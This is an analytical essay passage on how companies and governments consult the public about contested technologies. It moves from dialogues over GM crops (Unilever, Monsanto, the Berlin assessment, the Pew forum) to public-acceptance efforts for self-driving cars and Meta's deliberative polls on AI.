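Unilever, the British-Dutch maker of food and household goods, started talking to critics before most genetically modified (GM) foods were on sale. From 1994 to 2001, it met British environmental and consumer groups through a forum called the Contact Group (Doubleday, 2004, *Institutionalising non-governmental organisation dialogue at Unilever*). The two sides developed close working relations, and Unilever paid for academic research into public attitudes to GM food through the group.

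The food industry had good reason to want such research. In 1990 a British government committee approved a GM baker's yeast, expecting no trouble, but the reaction was so hostile that nobody ever used it. Derek Burke, the committee's chairman, describes this in *Immoral maize?* (Burke and Grove-White, 1997), a pair of opposing essays.

*Uncertain world* (Grove-White, 1997) was almost certainly one of the studies Unilever paid for. Researchers at Lancaster University produced it "in association with Unilever" and with help from the Green Alliance, an environmental group. The Green Alliance had already organised three meetings of regulators, companies and environmental groups. According to a briefing by Adams, none of the three sides was confident in the regulation of GM organisms.

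Robin Grove-White, who directed the Lancaster centre, described its new research in his half of *Immoral maize?* the same month. Many people expected to eat GM food because, as they put it, "there'll be no choice". They were cynical about the commercial motives behind it and doubted that the regulations would protect them. Given these findings, some buyers of a GM tomato purée may simply have been resigned to it, though officials had cited its excellent sales as evidence that the public was content. So Unilever seems to have paid for research with unwelcome findings for its own industry, which a company interested only in appearances would probably have avoided.

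The group's work also gave Unilever a new term for the public, "consumer-citizens". According to Doubleday, the term acknowledges that shoppers can think about their relationship with a company much as citizens would. This is more respectful than treating them as people who care only about price and taste. But citizens can vote for a government that bans a crop, whereas consumer-citizens can only tell the company what they think or stop buying its products. Buying a different margarine, for example, does little to express a concern about what GM crops might do to the countryside.

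In 1999 Unilever, Nestlé and the big British supermarkets announced that they would phase out GM ingredients. Just Food, a trade publication, was unsure what had persuaded Unilever and Nestlé, but it noted that more than a quarter of customers in a Tesco survey wanted no GM ingredients in their food, and that the proportion was rising. The Contact Group, which had been meeting for about five years by then, may have helped Unilever understand the objections, but the timing suggests that customers and competitors influenced the decision more.

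The company also did not conclude that the objectors had been right. Its chairman, Niall FitzGerald, later called for reopening the debate on GM food, and an angry environmentalist asked where he had been for the past two years. FitzGerald admitted that the industry had badly misjudged consumers' suspicions, but Marketing Week's *Niall produces food for thought* took his speech to mean that he saw GM food as a technical problem of communication.

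### Monsanto and the sterile seeds

Monsanto, the American company that dominated GM crops, began its dialogue during a crisis. One cause was "Terminator", the popular name for a genetic technique that would make a crop's seeds sterile so that farmers couldn't replant them. On 14 July 1999 the company's board met Gordon Conway, president of the Rockefeller Foundation. Vidal (1999) reported in The Guardian that Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, had invited Conway as part of a promise to consult more widely.

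The board expected a friendly talk, since the foundation had put more than $100 million into public research on GM crops. Instead, Conway criticised the company for over an hour. He argued that poor farmers could not afford new seed, and that the possible harm to them outweighed any benefit from protecting the technology. He told the directors, "Admit that you do not have all the answers." He had also told the press what he was going to say, and within hours his foundation publicly issued seven challenges to Monsanto.

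In early October Shapiro wrote to Conway that Monsanto would no longer pursue Terminator. Vidal thinks Conway's message had "finally got through", but other events may also have influenced the decision. India and Zimbabwe had effectively banned the technology, and the British company AstraZeneca had said it would not commercialise its own version. American maize exports to the European Union had reportedly fallen 96 percent in a year. Deutsche Bank had twice advised investors to sell Monsanto's shares, which had fallen 35 percent in a year while the American market rose 30 percent.

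Monsanto had no intention of giving up Terminator in July, when it had just reported six-month earnings of $476 million, up 5 percent. Protest and falling sales probably made some concession necessary, and Conway helped to determine which one. He was credible because he supported GM crops in general, and giving up sterile seeds would do Monsanto little harm because they were not yet on the market. He did not ask the company to withdraw its other GM crops, which were already spreading across American farms and which Shapiro had expected to cover 183 million acres within two years.

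In the same week as the letter, Shapiro spoke by video link to a business conference that Greenpeace was holding in Britain. "We forgot to listen", he said, and he admitted that Monsanto had antagonised more people than it had persuaded. Monsanto could not choose the audience or the agenda this time, because Greenpeace was the host. Shapiro apologised for the company's arrogance but not for its crops. According to The Irish Times' *Monsanto comes clean at a forum of its foes*, Monsanto's more cynical opponents thought it mainly feared that American farmers would abandon the technology if Europeans refused to buy the harvest.

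In December 2000 Monsanto published a pledge that included "an ongoing dialogue with all interested parties", then set up an external advisory council on biotechnology, whose members included the economist Jeffrey Sachs. A spokesman quoted by PR Watch, a critic of corporate publicity, said its role was "more in terms of listening". Conway had asked for prompt and full sharing of data and a global public debate. Monsanto offered to hear people's concerns and started a weekly newsletter about "a world of biotechnology benefits". Over two years of dialogue, it had given up one unreleased product and changed its tone, but it had never opened discussion of whether to grow GM crops at all.

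### The Berlin technology assessment

The obvious explanation for these limits is that Unilever and Monsanto had products to sell. A German experiment tests this explanation, because the federal research ministry funded it and a public research institute, the Wissenschaftszentrum Berlin (WZB), ran it. From 1991 to 1993, about 60 people from industry, environmental groups, government agencies and universities assessed crops genetically modified to survive a weedkiller that would normally kill them. *Transgenic Herbicide-Resistant Crops* (Van den Daele, Pühler and Sukopp, 1997) gives the organisers' account.

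The organisers tried to be fair. Of the 405,000 Deutschmarks they paid for expert reports and commentaries, 124,000 went to scientists from campaign groups and related organisations, and 33,000 to scientists from industry. Someone from the other side wrote a commentary on each report. A committee of six steered the project, with three seats for the organisers and one each for the regulators, the environmental and consumer groups, and industry. Any member could in effect veto a decision. This arrangement comes close to partnership on Arnstein's ladder, and no company board discussed so far gave its critics as much power over procedure.

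The critics lost the argument over which question the dialogue should address. At the first conference they asked to start from the problem of weeds and compare ways of dealing with it, including organic farming, which would have let participants ask whether anyone needed the new crops. The organisers preferred to start from the crops and examine their consequences. They argued that the broader approach would at least double the work. They also thought that a debate about need would have little practical effect, because German law did not let the state ban a product merely for being unnecessary. As a compromise, they commissioned one report on weed control in organic farming. Gill (1993), in *The Role of Technology Assessment in the Biotechnology Debate in Germany*, adds that the chemical companies' representatives had also rejected the broader approach. Bernhard Gill, a social scientist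 and an activist against the technology, had himself supported starting from the weeds.

So a public host with no product to sell chose much the same framing as a company might have. Public hosts can also have their own interests. In *Democratising Technology Choices?*, Levidow (2008) found that state-sponsored exercises of this kind in four European countries, including Germany, had aims ranging from making technology more democratic to countering "extreme" views.

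The assessment worked well within its chosen question. The Öko-Institut, a research institute critical of genetic engineering, argued that inserting a gene disturbs a plant's other genes in a way that does not happen in nature. Geneticists replied that plants' own "jumping genes" cause the same sort of disturbance when they move around the DNA. The organisers set out the dispute as 32 numbered claims and replies, so that anyone who still disagreed had to say where. When the institute's representative cited a paper by the geneticist Nina Fedoroff as evidence that jumping genes do not land at random, the organisers offered to ask her, but the institute declined. By the final conference, even the critics there accepted the comparison "as far as we know today", though the institute kept using its original argument elsewhere.

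The participants also made progress on one question of values. Everyone, including industry, agreed that GM food should carry a label, because shoppers have a right to avoid it for any reason, even a mistaken one. They couldn't agree about sugar and oil from GM crops, which are identical to the ordinary kinds. They accepted that campaigners might use the labels to organise boycotts. Accepting labels was a substantial concession by industry. Six years later, Monsanto was reportedly furious when the American agriculture secretary encouraged companies to label GM food voluntarily. Labels let shoppers refuse the food, but they don't help people who object to the crops being grown.

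### Why the environmental groups walked out

When the final conference opened in June 1993, the environmental groups and their associated research institutes withdrew. They gave four main reasons:

- Their members were largely unpaid and could not spare the time.
- Companies in the assessment had applied to plant GM crops outdoors without telling the other participants.
- They had received too many documents, too late, to check the proposed conclusions.
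- The organisers' staff had too much influence, and might not have summarised the results fairly.

The dispute about planting had started a year earlier, when it emerged that one of the companies was about to apply for a field trial of GM sugar beet. Most participants thought this would endanger the whole project, but a veto prevented the steering committee from taking a formal position. The company agreed to wait until after the final conference. Then the conference was delayed by six months, and the dispute resumed. Van den Daele and colleagues considered the complaint serious but thought that no company would join an assessment if it had to stop work for years. They noted that the environmental groups had also acted unilaterally, by giving the press their own version of the findings before the discussions were over.

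The groups offered to stay if they could have about a fifth of the final report for a dissenting opinion, and 50,000 Deutschmarks to write it. The organisers replied that the money had run out. They also had a rule against adding dissents that nobody else had commented on, which they thought forced people to answer one another's arguments. They acknowledged that the rule left them with the last word.

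The two sides drew opposite lessons from this. Wolfgang van den Daele and colleagues argued that people who join a fair procedure share control of the process but not of the result. In their view, because environmental groups had told the public that GM crops were dangerous, the groups had to let scientists test the claim and could not legitimately leave because they disliked the answer. In a later article, van den Daele suggested that the groups had found it hard to admit that warnings about risk had lost their political force.

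Gill quotes this remark in *Wider die technokratische Engführung der Risikodebatte* ("Against the technocratic narrowing of the risk debate"; Gill, 1996). He conceded that critics had not shown that the technique of gene transfer was harmful in itself, and he thought many of them confused uncertainty with danger. But he argued that the organisers had concentrated on the version of the criticism that was easiest to refute. A new crop can be risky because of the gene it contains, however the gene got there. Researchers had recently found that soybeans with a Brazil nut gene could cause allergic reactions, and nobody knows how to test for allergies to proteins that people have never eaten. More importantly, Gill thought the public dispute was about how people wanted to live, what they wanted to eat and how they wanted to farm, which the assessment had scarcely addressed. He noted that the book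 of the results carried a slogan about industry opening itself to dialogue.

The order of events supports parts of both accounts. The groups had objected to the question two years before there were any results, and to the field trial a year before, so they had not invented these complaints to escape an unwelcome conclusion. But they had accepted the work programme and taken part for two years, and they left just as the organisers presented draft conclusions that went against them, so the results probably contributed to their decision. Van den Daele and his colleagues agree with Gill that the participants' basic political disagreements were the same at the end as at the beginning.

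This dispute has continued for decades after the assessment. At a conference in June 2025, the sociologist Brian Wynne still complained that debate about new technologies considers only risk and leaves out the purposes behind them. In his view, people have "far broader legitimate concerns about innovations" (Wynne, 2025).

### The Pew forum and the price of consensus

The design of an American forum addressed several of the Berlin groups' complaints. The Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology, funded by a charitable foundation, convened the forum in May 2001 to seek agreement on how the government should regulate GM crops and animals. Its members came from companies such as Monsanto, DuPont and General Mills, from farming, and from critical groups such as the Union of Concerned Scientists. According to the Pew Initiative's *The Stakeholder Forum on Agricultural Biotechnology* (2003), which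 the members approved, professional mediators ran the meetings, but the members set the agendas, chose their own experts and had enough money for travel and outside research.

Even so, the forum's members did not question the technology. They agreed at the outset that companies would continue to develop GM products for the market. The organisers had consulted widely about whom to invite and chose people willing to work towards a consensus, so somebody who wanted no GM crops had little reason to take part. This was a reasonable way to choose members for a forum meant to improve regulation, but it meant that a neutral host, generous funding and control of the agenda were not enough to get the forum to discuss whether GM crops should be developed at all.

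They were not enough to produce agreement either. The members had planned five meetings in 16 months, but held 11 in two years, along with at least 46 smaller meetings and calls. They generally agreed on the principles and components of a good regulatory system, but not on the details of a full package of reforms. Since they thought an incomplete package would be useless, they ended the talks in May 2003 without consensus recommendations. Whole Foods Market, a grocery chain, had withdrawn in December 2002.

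Members said they had learned from one another and formed useful relationships. The outcome is somewhat reassuring for critics who worry about co-optation, because the campaign groups did not endorse a package they thought inadequate, even after two years of friendly meetings. But the meetings were confidential, so outsiders could not see which members had blocked which reforms. Brand and colleagues, who prefer compromise to consensus, would probably have advised the members to publish whatever they could agree on and explain their remaining disagreements.

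### What British campaign groups gained and lost

Most company dialogues leave less of a record than this, so interviews with participants are especially useful. Burchell and Cook's *Sleeping with the Enemy?* draws on 63 interviews and four focus groups with British campaign groups, large companies and the firms that run dialogues between them. The study covers many industries, not food in particular.

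Campaigners said they had learned how companies worked and what limited them, which helped them press for changes more effectively. Their organisations also became better known and could show supporters that they offered solutions as well as complaints. One campaigner had spent years "banging on the doors of the nuclear industry" and felt that refusing to enter when the doors finally opened would make that work pointless. Some companies also learned that they had misunderstood what the groups wanted.

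The main drawback for campaign groups was the time the dialogues took. A group might send two people to face a large team of executives and lawyers, and some felt that companies had "mined" them for information. One group spent two years helping a big retailer find responsible sources of timber, but within 12 months of the dialogue ending the retailer was again importing illegally harvested wood. Companies also tended to expect a group to stop campaigning during the talks. If the group agrees, the company can benefit from the talks for as long as they last without changing anything.

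Many groups responded by setting conditions. They asked for evidence that a company intended to change, and told it they would still go to the newspapers if they found something wrong. Some stopped taking part in dialogues altogether. Burchell and Cook therefore reject the idea that groups in a dialogue are simply passive victims of co-optation, though groups that had been fully co-opted might not have said so to a researcher.

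The interviews also offer evidence on whether protest or dialogue changes companies. One business participant said, "I don't really think we'd do this if we weren't campaigned against." Another thought it better for Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth to stay outside the dialogue, because companies would feel no pressure to change if everyone was busy talking to them. This fits what happened at Monsanto, where protest made the company willing to talk and the talks then influenced what it offered. A company that persuaded all its critics to join a dialogue would therefore lose much of its reason to listen to them.

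### Leaving as a form of dissent

Participants who cannot change the question a dialogue addresses can still refuse to endorse its conclusions, either by declining to join or by leaving in protest. The Gene-Ethical Network, a leading German campaign group, declined to join the Berlin assessment because it wanted to mobilise the public, and described this as a division of labour with the groups that did join. In 2010 Wynne and Helen Wallace, of the campaign group GeneWatch, resigned from the steering group for a British government agency's dialogue on GM food, alleging that the agency was using the dialogue for public relations, according to GMWatch's *Effective public engagement or bust*.

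Leaving a dialogue is most useful to campaign groups, because they depend heavily on public trust. Gill observed that politicians and companies can make a concession one day and contradict it the next without losing their power, whereas a campaign group has influence only as long as people believe it. If it stays in a forum that it considers unfair, it risks losing the public trust that made it worth inviting.

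But groups that leave can also lose influence. The Berlin groups' withdrawal did not stop the conference, and the organisers said that other participants still put forward the groups' views. The final report records that the groups did not endorse its conclusions, but they had no further part in discussing what those conclusions should be. Axon's advisers achieved more by resigning, since the company paused its Taser drone within days. They had quit over a single announcement that was already causing an outcry, whereas the Berlin groups were protesting about fairness, workload and field trials in a process that few outsiders had followed.

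Outsiders also have to judge whether a participant walked out because the forum was unfair or only because they were disappointed. Van den Daele and colleagues thought withdrawal was legitimate if the procedure was unfair, but recognised that the public might take any walkout as a sign of unfairness. Outsiders can learn little from Whole Foods' departure from the Pew forum, for example, because the forum's report gives the month the company left but not the reason.

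## Self-driving cars and the goal of public acceptance

Shoppers could refuse GM food by buying something else, which gave food companies a reason to talk to critics. Self-driving cars are harder to refuse, because even pedestrians who never buy a ride share the road with them. Developers still want public support, since they need permission to use public roads and will eventually need passengers. Many say openly that the purpose of their outreach is acceptance, so their motives require less guesswork than those behind ethics boards. It is less clear what happens to objections that better information would not remove.

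### From awareness to adoption

Jack Stilgoe and Tom Cohen helped to run a British public dialogue on self-driving vehicles. In *Rejecting acceptance* (2021), they write that the usual approach assumes people who become more aware of the technology will come to accept it and then adopt it.

Stilgoe and Cohen object that this model treats members of the public as users and not as citizens. People deciding whether to take a ride might care about the fare, comfort and crash risk, but as citizens they might also want a say in whether companies can test cars on their streets, who pays for changes to the roads, and whether the city should run more buses instead. Stilgoe and Cohen also criticise the model for presuming that the technology is well defined. A self-driving vehicle could be a private car, a shared taxi or a slow shuttle on a fixed route, so someone who says she accepts self-driving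 vehicles hasn't said which of these she accepts.

Some officials share the companies' goal of public acceptance. Stilgoe and Mladenović (2022), in *The politics of autonomous vehicles*, describe the start of a European Commission expert group that was to draft recommendations on matters such as road safety, privacy and fairness. A senior official told the group not to focus on whether automation was desirable or feasible, because the main objective was to increase the public's trust and acceptance.

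The model is partly right. Accurate information can save lives, because a driver who mistakes driver assistance for full automation may take her eyes off the road. But people who understand the technology can still disagree about who should benefit from it.

### Waymo's campaign and PAVE

In October 2017 Waymo launched a public education campaign in the Phoenix, Arizona, area, where it was testing its cars. Waymo's *Let's Talk Self-Driving Cars* (2017) names five partners, including Mothers Against Drunk Driving, the National Safety Council and a foundation for blind children. The campaign began with online, billboard and radio advertisements. Korosec (2017), in *Google's Waymo Is Putting Up Billboards to Build Trust in Self-Driving Cars*, described it as part education and part promotion. Waymo's post invited other people to join and share their "reasons for how this technology could change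 your life", but did not offer to change anything in response. The post also promised a driver that never gets drunk, tired or distracted, so Waymo was presumably hoping to hear from supporters.

Several of the partners represented people with a lot to gain from self-driving cars, such as those who cannot drive because they are blind, and Waymo was right to involve these groups. However, the longer list of partners that Waymo later published still included no drivers' union, taxi association or group that wanted fewer cars.

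A coalition called Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE) took a similar approach nationally in January 2019. Its first co-chairs were Audi's American company and the National Safety Council. Other founding members included General Motors, Daimler, Intel and the association of American public transport operators, according to Smart Cities Dive. In its launch statement, PAVE said its members believed in the technology's potential and considered it essential to inform the public. It planned hands-on demonstrations, workshops for officials and materials for car sales staff. This is what Arnstein called informing, though PAVE also promised to separate fact from rumour and speculation, which was useful at a time of considerable hype.

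PAVE later surveyed 1,200 American adults and found most of them wary. It attributed their mistrust to a lack of knowledge and exposure rather than to particular crashes. According to AASHTO Journal's *PAVE Survey*, 60 percent said more education and experience would improve their trust, and 58 percent said a ride would. These answers are only guesses about how they would feel later. People can also trust the car without wanting it in the city. A taxi driver who takes a ride and finds that the car drives well may worry more about his job than he did before.

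To its credit, PAVE has posted the abstract of *Rejecting acceptance* on its own website.

### What Audi and AI4People asked their experts

Audi put its goal in the title of its study, *Autonomous Driving on the Road to Social Acceptance*. The company arranged hour-long interviews with 19 experts on law, ethics and data. They included a lawyer from the Law Commission of England and Wales and the head of car testing at Consumer Reports, but also two senior people from Audi and a board member of its parent company, Volkswagen. On ethics, Audi asked about moral dilemmas and "how can we alleviate fears and win trust in technology?" On data, it asked how to overcome data protection obstacles. Both questions were about how to remove fears or obstacles, though an expert could still have said that some of the fears were justified or that people want the obstacles to stay.

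The experts did lower expectations, as most thought that people would still be driving most private cars in 2030. Audi offered the study to companies and policymakers to consider, but did not commit to acting on any of it.

One of the 19, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, was also the lead author of guidelines from the automotive committee of AI4People, a European forum on AI ethics. The committee consisted of industry experts and researchers. Lütge, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *AI4People*, say they wanted to give the industry a clearer moral compass "rather than additional barriers to innovation". They covered the ethics of the AI in vehicles but not the ethics of vehicles in general, so they did not ask whether a city should have more cars.

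Some of their recommendations would still be inconvenient for companies. They thought each country should consider appointing an organisation that could inspect a vehicle's code and data after a fatal crash. They also wanted companies to justify in writing how long a car gives its driver to take back control. Neither companies nor governments had to follow these recommendations.

The committee also took a position on whether passengers should be able to override the car. Lütge and colleagues concluded that an override is unnecessary at level 5, the highest level of automation, where the vehicle can drive itself in all conditions. They gave two good reasons. An override would make the vehicle less useful to people who cannot drive, and passengers who took over might be out of practice. They added that an override might give people the impression that the system could fail, but a passenger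 could reply that this possibility is a reason to have one.

### Uber's safety board

Uber set up an advisory board after one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car, a Volvo, was driving itself with a human operator on board when it struck her as she crossed a road. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the official investigation report. VentureBeat (2019) reports that Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which Uber said was to reduce erratic behaviour.

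A law firm that Uber hired to examine its safety culture recommended an independent board, and the company announced one in October 2019, nineteen months after the crash. Its six members included an aviation safety consultant, a former Boeing test pilot, a robotics academic and a former head of the federal agency for road safety. The board was to meet every quarter, review the self-driving unit's policies and suggest changes. Uber also asked it to look into ways to increase public understanding of self-driving vehicles, which gave the safety board some responsibility for public acceptance.

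The board members were well qualified to advise on how to run a test programme safely, but by the time they met, Uber had already returned its cars to the streets of Pittsburgh, so they were too late to advise on whether it should. Nobody on the board represented pedestrians or the residents of a test city. That matters because some safety decisions are partly about values. Stilgoe and Mladenović attribute Herzberg's death to choices that Uber's managers and engineers made about acceptable safety, including how to balance false alarms against missed hazards. Making a car ignore doubtful signals spares its passengers unnecessary braking, but it also means the car will sometimes fail to brake for a person. An aviation expert can explain this trade-off, but pedestrians have at least as strong a claim to a say in it.

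In August 2020 Uber promised to publish more safety information. Laing (2020), in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*, connects this promise with the official investigators, who had partly blamed the company's policies. The board may also have wanted Uber to publish more, but the investigators had criticized the company publicly, so it had to respond.

All six members, along with a specialist in truck safety, later joined the safety board at Aurora, the company that bought Uber's self-driving unit. The boards at SmithKline Beecham and DeepMind ended when their companies reorganised, so this is an unusual case of advisers continuing under a new owner. A new owner probably finds it easier to value advice on preventing crashes than advice on whether to have the product.

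### Which ethical issues companies write about

In *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021) at Delft University of Technology compared what companies and academics say about the ethics of self-driving vehicles. They found suitable business or technical reports from 29 of the 66 companies that had permits to test in California in June 2020. They checked these 86 documents by hand and by software for 21 ethical issues, and also reviewed 238 academic articles.

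More than half of the articles mentioned the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone must choose between letting a runaway trolley kill five people and diverting it so that it kills one. The equivalent for a self-driving car is an unavoidable crash in which the software determines who is hurt. The company reports discussed rare "edge cases" and how to test for them, but none discussed such a choice. Nuro, which makes delivery vehicles with nobody inside, came closest when it said that its vehicle could put people's safety ahead of its cargo.

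More companies addressed safety and cybersecurity than any other issue. No company addressed fairness, non-discrimination or justice. Public awareness and education ranked seventh of 21 issues, and the future of employment ranked thirteenth. Martinho and colleagues suggest that companies favour safety partly because engineers can offer solutions, and partly because sales depend on consumers' trust.

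One limit of the review is that companies write these reports for investors, customers and regulators, so the reports show how companies want to appear and may leave out internal discussions. The researchers also excluded blog posts and web pages, and took their list of issues from general guidelines on AI. Still, it is telling that none of the 29 companies included a paragraph about fairness, since a company that wanted to look ethical could easily have done so.

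Academics did little to fill this gap because so many were working on the trolley problem. More than two million people took part in an online experiment about whom a driverless car should spare. Stilgoe and Mladenović argue that this kind of ethics suits developers because it concerns the rules programmed into the car rather than the rules governments might impose on it. One of them heard a senior technology executive say of regulation, "the question is: do we kill the nun or the baby?" The companies and many of their academic critics were asking how the car should behave, but answering that question does not settle whether a city should allow the car, or on what terms.

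### The British public dialogue

The British government asked ordinary people a wider question, although its aims overlapped with the industry's. It called the exercise a "public acceptability dialogue". The chair of the oversight group ran the government's centre for self-driving vehicles. The car industry's trade body, a software company and Ford had seats in the group, as did charities for older people, road safety, and walking and cycling.

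*CAV public acceptability dialogue* (McCool, 2019) describes 15 workshops on connected and automated vehicles (CAVs). The consultancy Traverse and researchers from University College London held them in late 2018, three in each of five places. Recruiters described the topic only as the future of transport, to avoid attracting mainly enthusiasts, and 158 people completed at least two of the three sessions. Participants questioned specialists, and some tried a simulator or rode in a vehicle. They also chose five concerns from a list of 33, such as affordability or feeling in control, and used them to compare three possible futures with the present.

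The results fit the acceptance model badly. Before the dialogue began, most participants expected CAVs to be good for them and their families. That share fell after the first workshop but remained a majority throughout. As participants got answers, they thought of new questions and concerns. Riding in a pod at ten miles an hour persuaded some that full automation was further away than they had assumed. Information and direct experience gave people a more detailed view of the technology without making that view steadily more favourable.

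The participants' comfort with full automation depended on six main conditions:

- CAVs must be proven safe and secure.
- Everyone must be able to get the benefits.
- The technology must be good for society and good for jobs.
- People must stay in control of their transport choices.
- There must be clear guidance on who is accountable.
- New bodies should oversee the technology.

A company can do a lot to meet the first condition by itself, although most participants said that being safer on average would not be enough for CAVs. Meeting the others would require new laws, public money or concessions from companies. For example, participants wanted national policies to deal with job losses, with training and new work for the people affected. An education campaign cannot meet conditions like these, because the participants were asking governments and companies to change.

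The dialogue also had framing problems. The organisers had planned to ask about the government's role in developing and deploying the technology, but dropped this to make time to discuss shared vehicles. Participants brought it up anyway, and asked for a new regulator. Many also thought automation was coming whatever the public wanted, much as people in the 1990s expected to eat GM food because they would have no choice. A few said they would not use a CAV under any circumstances, and some of these thought investment in public transport mattered more. The report records this view, which people had no obvious way to express in Waymo's campaign.

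Stilgoe wrote in Research Professional News that earlier exercises had mostly treated people as potential consumers, whereas this one treated them as citizens. He had helped run it, so he was not a neutral judge, but the list of conditions supports his claim. He also warned against reading the results as either an endorsement or a veto, and noted that the minister responsible had emphasised the positive findings.

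The official who chaired the oversight group guaranteed that the participants' views would influence policy, but he did not say how anyone could check. The language of acceptance continued in DG Cities' *Innovating Through Public Engagement*, a report on how to move the technology "towards acceptance and adoption". The report came out of a British trial of self-driving services, led by the software company Oxbotica, that ran until autumn 2021. In later research, the Department for Transport wanted both to learn what the public required and to raise public awareness.

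### Turning values into design requirements

A company that wants to use people's remarks about fairness or freedom still has to translate them into something an engineer can build. In *Organizing a Collaborative Development of Technological Design Requirements*, Flipse and Puylaert (2017) tested a way to do this in the Netherlands.

They began with six interviews, including one each with a manufacturer, a government representative, a likely buyer and someone unlikely to buy. Surveys on self-driving cars often get vague answers because people imagine different cars, so the interviewees made a brochure for their ideal one. This produced 72 statements, which experts grouped into seven values, such as safety, traffic flow and self-determination. The researchers added security from the literature. Then 144 people divided 80 points among the eight values. Safety ranked first for every group except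 the manufacturers, but only seven manufacturers answered and they disagreed widely among themselves.

In the last step, small groups agreed on a common set of priorities and turned the values into requirements. For safety, they specified that automated vehicles should have 95 percent fewer accidents than current cars. For traffic flow, one requirement was that people without an automated car should have journeys at least as quick as before. A manufacturer who thought only about users would have little reason to include this requirement, because it protects people who will never be the company's customers.

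A conversation about values can produce written design requirements. But Flipse and Puylaert could not get real representatives to attend the workshops, so engineering students played the four roles. A student playing a manufacturer can promise 95 percent fewer accidents without having to deliver them. Nobody built anything to the requirements, so the experiment could not show whether such talks would change a real car, and the researchers acknowledge that a company would remain free to do nothing.

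They also limit the conversation in advance. In their view, constructive dialogue should inform innovators critically but should not let others "prohibit, restrict or hijack the innovation process". They accept that people could usefully discuss whether automated driving is the right future for transport, but they did not design their method for that discussion, and they doubt the method would suit groups with completely opposed views.

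### Robotaxis and the people who drive for a living

By 2024 the industry was talking about rebuilding trust. In the World Economic Forum article *Driving trust*, Alonso cites an index of American consumers' confidence in self-driving vehicles that had fallen two points in a year, to 37 out of 100. Most of the industry leaders she quotes recommended better safety engineering or clearer communication. Jeffrey Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency, instead asked companies to share their data, agree with the city on how to measure performance, and fix problems before expanding too quickly. These steps would help a city hold a company to account whether or not residents trusted it.

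Two years later, unions and the taxi lobby were helping to keep Waymo out of New York, and Minneapolis was considering a proposal to put a paid driver in every driverless taxi. Contrary to the acceptance model, as the cars became more familiar, supporters and opponents both found more evidence to use, from safety data to blocked traffic.

The Minneapolis rule would remove much of the commercial reason for robotaxis. Stilgoe and Mladenović point out that the business case may rest on saving labour costs. They add that automation moves work around more than it eliminates it, since robotaxi companies still need people for mapping, remote operation and customer support. That is a fair point about the economy as a whole, but it will not reassure an Uber driver in Minneapolis unless one of those jobs is nearby and open to him.

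Drivers like him do not fit the acceptance model, because they could lose income whether or not they ever ride in the car. Waymo had chosen campaign partners who mostly spoke for future passengers and road safety, so it had little to say to these drivers. It could offer them, for example, a slower expansion, money for retraining or a guaranteed share of the new jobs. Participants in the British workshops had asked for this kind of help in 2018, when companies and governments had more time to plan it.

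## Public deliberation paid for by AI companies

The British workshops advised a government, which could turn the participants' conditions into law. When a company hosts a public deliberation about its own products, it alone decides whether the answers change anything. Since 2022 Meta has hosted six of these events, which it calls community forums, including one with five other companies. They offer a chance to check whether the public's answers affect a product.

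### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed the deliberative poll in the late 1980s. Governments and civil society groups were the usual sponsors until Meta adopted the method in 2022. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), the lab's account of Meta's 2023 forum on AI chatbots, is detailed enough to show where a sponsor could influence the process.

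To find participants, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 16,344 adults from its volunteer panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About a third were interested in a weekend of online discussion. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and assigned the other 1,502 to a control group, which would answer the surveys without deliberating. About 9 percent of those surveyed, or 1,545 people, took part in the discussion. The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's population on characteristics such as age, gender and education.

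Weighting of this kind can't correct for interest in the topic. Almost 60 percent of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so people curious about AI were probably more likely to sign up. The control group doesn't solve this problem, because its members had also said they were interested.

Participants then received a 50-page briefing on how chatbots work and the topics for discussion. The agenda had 38 proposals, each with arguments for and against. An advisory committee vetted the materials because a sponsor could tilt the result by supplying weak arguments for one side.

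Participants met by video in groups of about ten on each of two days. Software queued speakers, limited each turn to 45 seconds, prompted quiet people to speak and moved the group through the proposals. Democracy Technologies, a publication that observed the event, noticed that many people did not realise they could end a turn early, so their groups sat in silence. Each group also drafted questions, and a panel of six experts answered the ones that participants voted for. The advisory committee provided many of the experts, so whoever picks the committee has some influence over what participants read and whom they hear.

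Finally, participants answer the same survey questions again. The control group does too, which helps researchers separate the effect of the deliberation from the effect of, say, a news story about AI that week.

Stanford ran the 2023 process and published the report, so Meta would have found it hard to falsify the results. But Meta chose the four countries and, probably most important, its generative AI and governance teams set the topics with Stanford.

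### One result from virtual reality

Meta lists the first five forums below on its website, and Stanford published the results of the sixth in June 2026.

| Date | Topic | Countries | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Climate misinformation | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, United States | 257 |
| December 2022 | Bullying in virtual reality | 32 countries | 6,488 |
| October 2023 | AI chatbots | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 |
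| October 2024 | AI agents | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 |
| November 2025 | AI agents (with other companies) | India, United States | 503 |
| November 2025 | AI glasses | United States | 319 |

The virtual reality forum was Meta's first deliberative poll, so the company has had the most time to act on it. It mainly concerned "members-only" spaces, private virtual worlds that people join by consent. Participants considered 56 proposals about how far companies like Meta should go to prevent bullying and harassment there.

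Support for giving companies access to video recordings from these private spaces rose from 59 to 71 percent, according to *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab*. Support for making the creators of spaces with repeated bullying take a course in moderation rose from 67 to 78 percent. Harsher penalties had less support, with only 43 percent wanting companies to remove such spaces and 45 percent wanting to ban their creators from making more. All the penalties in the lab's summary were for creators, and none were for companies that failed to deal with bullying.

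By the end of the forum, 79 percent of participants were confident that Meta would take the results seriously. Meta says the forum "played a direct role" in one product change. It offered creators on Horizon, its virtual reality platform, a tool called mute assist that automatically detects speech. But Meta describes mute assist as a tool for public worlds, and the forum concentrated on private ones. The forum could still have influenced the change, because participants also answered questions about public spaces.

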